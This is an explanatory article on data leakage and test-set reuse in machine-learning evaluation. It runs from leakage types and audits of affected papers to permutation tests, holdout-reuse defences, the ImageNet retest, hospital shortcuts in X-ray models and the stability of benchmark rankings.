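| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developer reports the accuracy on the training images |
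| Preprocessing on training and test data together | The developer copies pneumonia images to balance the classes, then splits |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | The developer uses the whole archive to find the 50 image measurements that best indicate pneumonia |
| Duplicates | The same image is in the archive under two file names |
| Illegitimate features | One input is whether the patient later received antibiotics |
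| Temporal leakage | The model trains on this year's patients and has to "predict" last year's |
| Dependence between training and test data | Images of one patient are on both sides |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The test set leaves out borderline cases |

The last type goes beyond the usual meaning of leakage, since no information about the test set reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes scores too high.

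### Why the counts are not a rate

Kapoor and Narayanan continue their count online in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The latest version, from May 2024, lists 648 affected papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Only 20 of these reviews have a figure for how many papers they examined; the other 21 list only affected papers, in several cases just one. Across those 20 reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were affected, but the share ranges from 15% in a review of neuroimaging to 100% in one of satellite imaging. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers.

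The 55% could be too high for science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a field if they suspect problems there. It could also be too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. Kapoor and Narayanan present their total as a lower bound on the number of affected papers, not as the result of a coherent sample.

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer count for one narrow topic. It reviews 101 papers that used the public EEG dataset DEAP to recognise emotions. In 58 papers, the researchers had apparently cut recordings into segments and then split the segments at random. Of the 37 papers that reduced the number of features, only two clearly did so using the training data alone. Nearly 87% of the papers reviewed had at least one of four errors. Khan and colleagues favoured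 highly cited papers and had to judge most procedures from the text, so the 87% figure isn't an exact rate for the topic.

### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined whether leakage had changed the conclusions of research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists try to make these predictions from data such as a country's GDP and poverty rate, and several papers had reported that complex models like random forests do this far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a train/test split and shared all their code and data.

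Four of the 12 papers had leaks, and they were the only four that claimed that complex models were clearly better. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex models were better able to exploit them.

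All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers. Another of the 12 papers had no leak, but its comparison was still weak because the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The 95% interval for its model's AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model did not perform significantly better than older ones.

### Measuring one leak at a time

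To measure the effect of each type separately, Sharma and Roth ran the same algorithms with and without one deliberate leak. Sharma made 600 such comparisons, using eight datasets, five leaks, three algorithms and five splits. The table gives the average inflation in points of AUC, where one point is 0.01:

| Leak | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all the data | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | – |
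| Copies of test rows in the training set | 1.52 | 1.3 to 2.6 for models that memorise easily |
| Choosing features with all the data | 1.93 | 0.1 on ordinary datasets, 1.8 with many features |
| Target encoding with all the data | 2.42 | 2.1 |

Scaling subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If 200 of 1,000 rows are for testing, computing the mean from all 1,000 rows instead of the 800 training rows typically moves it by only 1.6% of a standard deviation. The shift is the same for every row and doesn't depend on the row's label, so the model can learn almost nothing from it.

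Scaling isn't always harmless, though. Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example with four small batches of data that differed in both their measurements and their share of positive cases. Scaling with all the data raised accuracy from 82.5% to 88.3%, but they chose these numbers to illustrate the danger. The civil-war papers show that filling in missing values can also do serious damage. Sharma probably found no harm because a median hardly depends on any single row, whereas more elaborate methods estimate each missing value from the row's other columns, which may include the label.

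Copied rows raise the score in the same way as memorised benchmark questions do, so they help most if a model memorises easily. Roth compared six algorithms by dividing the mean inflation in AUC by its standard deviation across datasets:

| Algorithm | 5% copies | 10% copies | 30% copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
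| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Single decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

A decision tree can keep dividing the data until every training row has its own branch, while logistic regression has only one coefficient per feature. The exact order of the algorithms is less certain than the overall pattern, because Roth tested some of them on only about half of the datasets. Sharma found the same contrast, with copies adding 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression.

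Developers often copy rows to give a rare class more weight. If they do this before splitting, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new rows between existing ones, doesn't avoid this problem. Roth found that it inflated the AUC about as much as exact copies did.

Feature selection leaks when it uses the test rows because, with enough useless features, some will match the labels by chance. With 60 rows and 10,000 features of pure noise, the best feature typically has a correlation of about 0.5 with the label. If it was selected using all 60 rows, the match extends to the test rows. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example in which a model reaches 93.3% accuracy on random labels, but only 51.7% when features are selected using the training rows alone. In Roth's experiments, the inflation averaged 1.8 points on datasets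 with more than one feature for every ten rows, and reached 10 points on some. Of Sharma's three algorithms, random forests were the least affected by this kind of leakage, with inflation of 0.74 points against about 2.5 for the other two, perhaps because they can ignore irrelevant features.

Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its rows, which leaks test labels if the average includes test rows. Suppose each X-ray comes with the code of the radiographer who took it, there are five images per code, and the code is unrelated to pneumonia. If the other four images are clear, the encoded value is 0.2 when the test image shows pneumonia and 0 when it doesn't. With a 10% pneumonia rate, this worthless feature alone would have an AUC of 0.86. With 50 images per code, each label has less effect on the average, and the AUC would be about 0.63.

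Sharma added a meaningless category of this kind to each dataset. For logistic regression, the inflation fell from 5.87 points with two rows per category to 2.87 with five and 0.61 with fifty. These figures are smaller than the calculation suggests because the datasets also had useful features and many scores were already close to the maximum.

The averages don't establish that target encoding is worse than copying rows. Sharma copied 20% of the test rows, used about five rows per category and added at least 150 noise features to each dataset, and other choices could have reversed the ranking. The 95% intervals, 0.6 to 4.9 points for target encoding and 0.4 to 2.8 for copying, also overlap widely.

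Neither experiment measures how much leakage comes from patients, places or families of similar items. Sharma used only random splits of tables with supposedly independent rows. Roth tested grouping on one dataset, of advertising clicks, where it made a difference of 1 point, because most public datasets no longer contain the columns that identify people. If the rows of a dataset are secretly related, both the leaky and the clean version benefit, and the difference between them doesn't show it. The 47-point drop for Alzheimer's disease in the EEG recordings is far larger than any average in these experiments. (Roth also measured the effect of reporting only the best of several seeds, which is a misuse of the test score and not a fault in the split.)

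### Using a coarser split

If a model benefits from having related records in both the training and test sets, its score should fall when the developer keeps larger groups of records on the same side of the split. For the X-rays, the developer can compare splits by image, by patient, and by scanner, using training sets of the same size. The developer needs to repeat each kind of split several times.

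A lower score can also have other causes, as Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, shows with 2,015 samples from 14 studies of ovarian cancer. The task was to predict three-year survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. The table changes one thing at a time:

| Split | Genes used | Deliberately leaky inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| By study | Best 100, chosen in the training part | None | 0.610 |
| By study | All 2,000 | None | 0.682 |
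| By sample | All 2,000 | None | 0.717 |
| By sample | All 2,000 | Three | 0.810 |

Of the 0.200 gap between the first and last rows, 0.072 comes from using more genes, which is a legitimate change to the algorithm and not leakage. The leaky inputs account for 0.093 and the split for 0.035, although these shares might have been different if Korkmaz had made the changes in another order. Even the 0.035 may not all be leakage, because data from a new study also comes from a different laboratory and different patients.

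### Predicting identity

A developer can check for possible leakage by training a separate model to predict which patient or scanner an X-ray comes from. Fomin did this with the sources of harmful prompts, and Ploton and colleagues did it with the coordinates of forests. If the origin of the data is easy to predict, a leak is possible, but it affects the score only if the origin also helps predict the label.

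To find out, the developer can predict each test label from the labels of the same patient's training images, without looking at the test image. In the extreme example where a coin flip decided each patient's diagnosis, this lookup would be right 99.6% of the time, the same as the model. If the lookup does no better than always answering "clear", the patient's training labels don't help, though the model may still pick up subtler patterns.

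### Searching for near-duplicates

Checking patient numbers won't catch a patient who registered twice or an image that a hospital exported in two formats. The 10,000 X-rays form about 50 million pairs, so the developer needs an automatic search. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) describes a method that turns each image into a list of numbers and finds its nearest neighbours. The method found images shared between training and test sets in all seven datasets examined, with up to 10% leakage.

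The amount of leakage found depends on how similar two items must be to count as copies. In the ovarian-cancer data, Korkmaz found 21,435 very similar pairs with one sample in the training set and one in the test set, even when whole studies were held out. Korkmaz argues that these pairs didn't inflate the score of 0.610, because samples from the same study always stayed together. But the pairs connect different studies, so if many of them come from the same patient, 0.610 may also be too high. They make up only about 1% of all pairs, though, and some may be tumours from different patients with similar gene activity.

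An audit can also miss copies because it lacks the information needed to find them. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared case numbers to check whether models had trained on the microscope images used to test them. Some models' training data had no case numbers or came from undisclosed sources, so these models could have trained on test images even where the audit found no overlap.

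### Testing with permuted labels

When the labels are random, no honest procedure can predict them. This gives a test of the whole pipeline:

1. Shuffle the labels between independent units. For the X-rays, this means giving each patient's four labels, as a set, to another patient.
2. Repeat everything that uses the labels, including feature selection, tuning and training.
3. Calculate the AUC on the test set, and repeat the whole procedure with new shuffles.

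With shuffled labels, the average AUC should be 0.5, and a clearly higher value means information is leaking. The developer must shuffle by patient, because shuffling the 10,000 labels individually would break the link between images of the same patient. In the coin-flip example with a split by image, accuracy stays at 99.6% after shuffling by patient, which exposes the leak, but falls to 50% after shuffling by image, which hides it.

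Khan and colleagues tested for leakage by attaching EEG sensors to a watermelon and giving the recordings random labels. When they cut the recordings into segments and split the segments at random, accuracy rose far above chance, much as it did with human recordings. Accuracy on the human data rose from about 53% without cutting to over 90% with six segments per recording, but stayed at about 52% when all segments of a recording were on the same side of the split. Choosing features using all the data, including the test data, also raised accuracy on the watermelon recordings by 17 percentage points.

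People also use permuted labels in a different test, to calculate a p-value. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005. This is evidence that the model predicts the real labels better than chance, but a leak could be the reason. In Korkmaz's simulations, a quick version of the test that shuffles the labels without retraining the model gave a significant result for 84% of the datasets that had a real signal and no leak.

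A test with permuted labels can't detect leakage from an illegitimate input, such as later antibiotic treatment, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between that input and pneumonia. It also can't detect unrecognised duplicates, because shuffling usually gives the copies different labels.

### Looking for inputs that give away the answer

bioLeak, the R package that Korkmaz describes, checks how well each input predicts the outcome on its own and flags any with an AUC of 0.95 or more. This catches crude leaks. It missed all three leaky inputs in the ovarian-cancer data, even though one of them was the outcome itself with random noise added. A second check that looks at all inputs together did detect a problem (p = 0.01).

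No statistical check can show whether an input is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it. For the X-rays, the developer has to find out when each piece of information became available. A scanner number is known before the diagnosis, but a note about treatment usually isn't. The image itself can contain similar clues, such as a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis.

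*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes as warning signs of leakage. These are reasons to investigate, but a leak that raises AUC by two points would probably cause none of them.

### Preventing leaks

Most leaks are cheaper to prevent than to find. For the X-ray archive, a developer could work in this order:

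1. Search for near-duplicates and for patients with two numbers, and combine the records that belong together.
2. Assign each patient to training, validation or test with a stable hash of the patient number.
3. Have the program stop with an error if any patient is on two sides.
4. Fit scaling, missing values, feature selection and target encoding on the training part only, and create any extra copies of rare cases there too. In cross-validation, do this again for every fold.
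5. Save the split and the test predictions so that others can recalculate the results.

bioLeak automates much of this. It can keep patients, laboratory batches or whole studies together, or split by time, and it repeats the preprocessing inside each training fold. Afterwards it runs the permutation test, searches for near-duplicates and suspicious inputs, and writes a report. But the developer still has to say which column identifies the patient. If that column is missing or wrong, the package will split the data incorrectly.

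Baygin and colleagues offer a 14-item checklist for authors and reviewers. They ask for the number of independent units as well as the number of rows, and treat "10-fold CV" without a stated unit as a red flag, meaning that the analysis needs clarification but isn't necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers must argue that their training and test data are separate, that every input is legitimate and that the test set represents the population their claim is about. They report that the form would have revealed the leaks in all four civil-war papers. But researchers can give wrong answers, and outsiders can check them only if they have the code and data. Of the 101 papers on recognising emotions, eight linked to code or a trained model, and most of those links lacked what was needed to repeat the experiments.

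## What can a clean random split still miss?

A random split can be free of leaks and still produce a misleading score. If developers pick the best of many models by test score, its score is partly luck, though with a large test set this usually adds less than a percentage point. A bigger danger is a pattern that holds throughout the dataset but not elsewhere, such as a link between a hospital's marks on its X-rays and a disease. A random split puts the pattern in both the training and test sets, so a model that relies on it scores well on the test set and then does badly at another hospital.

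### The best of many equal models

Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 90% and tests each on the same 1,000 X-rays, one per patient. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the models' errors are independent, the scores behave like 20 draws from a normal distribution, the highest of which is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring model will therefore score about 91.8%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

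| Models tested | Winner's lead over the truth, in standard errors | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 91.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 91.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93.1% |

Real models tend to fail on the same images, which makes the gain smaller. If every two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because luck that all the models share doesn't change their ranking. For the two vendors' X-ray models compared earlier, $\rho$ is about 0.64. Twenty models as similar as those two would give a gain of 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

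Choosing the winner on validation data avoids this problem, but if a paper reports only the best of 20 test scores, readers can't correct for the selection.

Roth measured the same effect with random seeds. Picking the best of ten seeds by test score raised the reported AUC by 0.045 on average, with an increase on 92% of the datasets. In a second experiment, the gain for random forests was 0.016 with ten seeds and 0.026 with a hundred. Logistic regression gained nothing because it produces the same model with every seed.

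Roth concludes that the gain vanishes by 5,000 examples. It was 0.059 with 2,000 examples, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. But the last two figures come from a different group of datasets, which may explain much of the drop. If only the number of examples mattered, the gain should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, to about 0.037 with 5,000 examples.

Picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random, and the gain was still 0.039 with 10,000 examples. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain at 10,000 examples to real differences between configurations rather than luck, but only about 12% at 2,000.

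### When each model depends on earlier scores

If the developer fixes the list of models before seeing any test score, the correction is simple. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for all $k$ models at once:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2m}}.$$

With $m=1{,}000$ test images, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for 20 and 7.3 for 1,000. These margins no longer hold if the developer uses earlier test scores to design the next model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the model then depends on the test data, so its test score can keep rising while its true performance doesn't.

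Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone could exploit this in a machine-learning competition with a public leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes/no labels:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each question, the majority answer among the lists kept.

Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these advantages. By a normal approximation, the final list would score about 61%, while the best of the 1,000 original lists would score only about 52.6%. On new questions, the method is right half the time.

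The same thing can happen by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. An imaginary analyst discarded every feature whose correlation with the label was tiny or had different signs in the two sets. From the rest, the analyst combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50%. The score was too high because the analyst had already used the holdout set to check the features, a step that sounds like good practice.

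### Two ways to limit the feedback

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. It compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
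4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Together, these steps provide differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example has much influence on the answers. This makes it hard to fit a model to the holdout set's quirks. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them count against the budget. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracies were off by at most about 0.04.

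A threshold of 0.04 is too coarse to separate two models that differ by half a point. The formal guarantee also requires about 70 million holdout examples for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and note that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. So there are relatively few possible histories of feedback, and Hoeffding's inequality only has to cover the models those histories could lead to. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's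 worst-case error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for an ordinary leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt recalculated the results of a real competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed, so the Ladder seems to do little harm to honest participants. It is weaker against people with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

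### How much harm reuse has done

Researchers have tested thousands of models on the same public benchmarks without any such protection, and the damage seems small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle usually divides the test examples at random into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores it reveals at the end. Since both parts come from the same population, consistently higher public scores are a sign of overfitting through reuse.

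In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two points and equally often in either direction. Of the five exceptions, one had a split that wasn't random and the other four had very small test sets, including one with 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions and showed no clear overfitting, but its public test set had almost 250,000 examples.

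Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most closely adapted to the public scores. In two of the four most popular competitions, the public and private scores differed by about a point, and in one of these two the private scores were higher. A more sensitive statistical test showed larger gaps than chance would produce in several competitions, so there was probably some mild overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, so these results may not apply to a developer who can check the test score without limit.

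Blum and Hardt suggest that the effect may be small because researchers pay attention to a new result only when it is clearly better than the previous best, which is in effect using the Ladder. The effect may also be small because popular models make many of the same errors, which reduces the gain from selection, as it did for the X-ray models.

### Why scores fell on a new ImageNet test

The best-known check of a reused test set found a large drop in accuracy, which people often blame on reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of images. They used the same website as the original test set, a similar period, and the same instructions for the people who checked the images. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to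 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The models' ranking stayed almost the same.

They considered three causes:

- *Chance.* With 10,000 images, the margin of error is at most one point, so chance can't explain the drop.
- *Reuse of the old test set.* Newer models came after more years of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost more. In fact they lost slightly less: each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one.
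- *Different images.* Recht and colleagues consider this the main cause. The new images were slightly harder for the models.

To test the third explanation, they built three test sets from the same pool of new images. They had asked at least ten people per image whether it showed the intended object, and they selected images by the share who said yes:

| Selection of images | Average share of yes answers | Change in accuracy |
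|---|---|---|
| Similar shares to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, but the choice among them changed accuracy by 14 points. The old images had an average share of 0.71, so by this measure the first new set should have been no harder, yet it was. With about ten answers per image, the shares are noisy. If most images in the pool were less clear than the old ones, some would have reached a high share by luck, making the set harder than it seemed.

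Recht and colleagues can't rule out that reusing the test set raised every model's score by the same amount. But their results don't support the common claim that reuse caused the drop. Roth, for example, cites the new test set as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A clean random split can miss a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset without reliably indicating what the model should detect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept each patient's images on one side of the split. A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the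 same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The two collections had very different pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of all images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. A model that gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, without looking for pneumonia at all, would have an AUC of

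$$\frac{1+0.91-0.20}{2}\approx0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on the test set. The networks could easily have used this shortcut, because another network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

The network with an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, at least as high as within either hospital, so it didn't get worse at recognising pneumonia there. The pooled score was high because it included many easy comparisons between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other.

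A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new patients from the two hospitals than when the rates were equal, but it did no better on patients from Indiana.

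The AUC of 0.931 is a valid estimate for new patients from the same mixture of hospitals, the population the random split represents. It isn't useful for a doctor who knows which hospital the patient is in. The developer could have noticed the problem without outside data by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, or by training on one hospital and testing on the other.

A dataset from one hospital can have shortcuts too. The networks also recognised which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray, and departments can have very different rates of disease.

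### Testing on data from elsewhere

External validation means testing a finished model on data from another source, such as a different hospital. It can reveal shortcuts the developer hasn't thought of. In Zech and colleagues' study, models performed significantly worse on external data in three of five comparisons.

The other two comparisons don't show that the models worked equally well elsewhere. The network trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.725 in Indiana. But the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a drop of 0.1.

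Performance can fall even when new data come from the same place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran until January 2022. Albzour's leukaemia model (2026) also scored lower on new patients, as did Fomin's detector of harmful prompts (2026) on unseen datasets.

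A single external test covers only one other population. A model that works in Indiana may still fail at a hospital with different scanners, so several small external datasets can be more informative than one large one.

### Models that differ only outside the test

Suppose a shadow in the lung and a mark left by a portable scanner always appear together in one archive, because staff use the portable scanner for the sickest patients. One model identifies pneumonia by the shadow and another by the mark. They give the same answer on every test image from this archive, so their scores are identical. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the first model still works, but the second labels every patient as having pneumonia.

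D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good models the algorithm will produce, and these models can behave differently when the population changes. Which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. Retraining with new seeds won't reveal the problem if the developer looks only at ordinary test scores, because the scores will all be about the same.

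If the two signs disagree on 1% of images, the models give different answers on about ten images in a test set of 1,000. The models may still have equal accuracy, but a developer who compares their answers image by image can look at those ten and may notice the scanner mark.

A more direct method is a stress test, which deliberately separates signs that usually occur together. Here it could use portable X-rays of people without pneumonia. If models with different seeds have similar ordinary scores but very different scores on the stress test, the training data didn't determine which sign they learned to use. The developer then needs training examples in which the signs point to different diagnoses. But someone has to suspect the scanner mark before they can build the test.

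### Should developers make the split harder?

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), by Søgaard and colleagues, argues that random splits are a poor default for language data. Many language benchmarks come with a standard split, often based on the order in which the texts appeared. In 2019, Gorman and Bedrick found that systems ranked differently on standard and random splits, and recommended random splits so that a ranking wouldn't depend on one particular division. Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits consistently overestimate how well a system will do on new samples of text. In their experiments, random splits gave the worst estimates and standard splits gave slightly better ones. They recommend collecting more varied data or, if that isn't possible, using an adversarial split, which makes the training and test sets as different as possible.

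The two groups were partly asking different questions. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know whether one system is really better than another on texts from the same source, and random splits are suitable for that. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to predict performance on texts from other sources, which they couldn't do with a random split of a single source.

An adversarial split doesn't necessarily predict performance in the intended use either. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library with 31 ways of splitting data, includes an example using a simple artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes. The same kind of classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. Any of these six scores is a good guide to performance in the intended use only if its split resembles that use. Wadoux and colleagues made the same objection to spatial cross-validation.

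An adversarial split is therefore better for stress-testing a model than for estimating its future accuracy. It also can't reveal a quirk that all the data share, such as one hospital's way of marking its X-rays.

### Do rankings survive a shift?

Even if scores fall on new data, a benchmark can still be useful for choosing between models, as long as their order stays the same. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of why it did on ImageNet. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with skill $s$ classifies it correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model's accuracy is then

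$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

A more skilled model is more accurate at every $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so harder images lower the scores without changing the models' order. For example, if the harder images lower the value in brackets by 0.35, accuracies of 80% and 75% become 69% and 63%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the real results gives almost the same figures, though they offer this model only as an illustration.

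A single score isn't enough to compare models that rely on different signs. If the model that uses the scanner mark scores 91% in the archive and the one that uses the shadow scores 90%, their ranking will reverse at the hospital with portable scanners. In Lavertu and colleagues' peptide experiment, a neural network's clear lead on a random split similarly disappeared on new families.

Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), considers model rankings the main scientific result of benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that models which do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other image datasets, but their scores don't carry over. The strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible, except in size. When they trained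 the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

That result applies to learning algorithms, because each architecture was trained on the new data. It doesn't mean that already trained models will keep their ranking when a hospital uses them without retraining. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a benchmark score supports a wider scientific claim only under further assumptions, and examines those assumptions for image recognition, weather forecasts and predictions about people's lives.

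Hardt doesn't expect the stability of the ImageNet rankings to extend to current language-model benchmarks. Some models may have seen more material resembling the test during pretraining, which can put a worse model ahead. He suggests fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them, so that they are equally well prepared. These benchmarks also often combine rankings from many tasks into one. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to irrelevant changes. In some popular benchmarks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.
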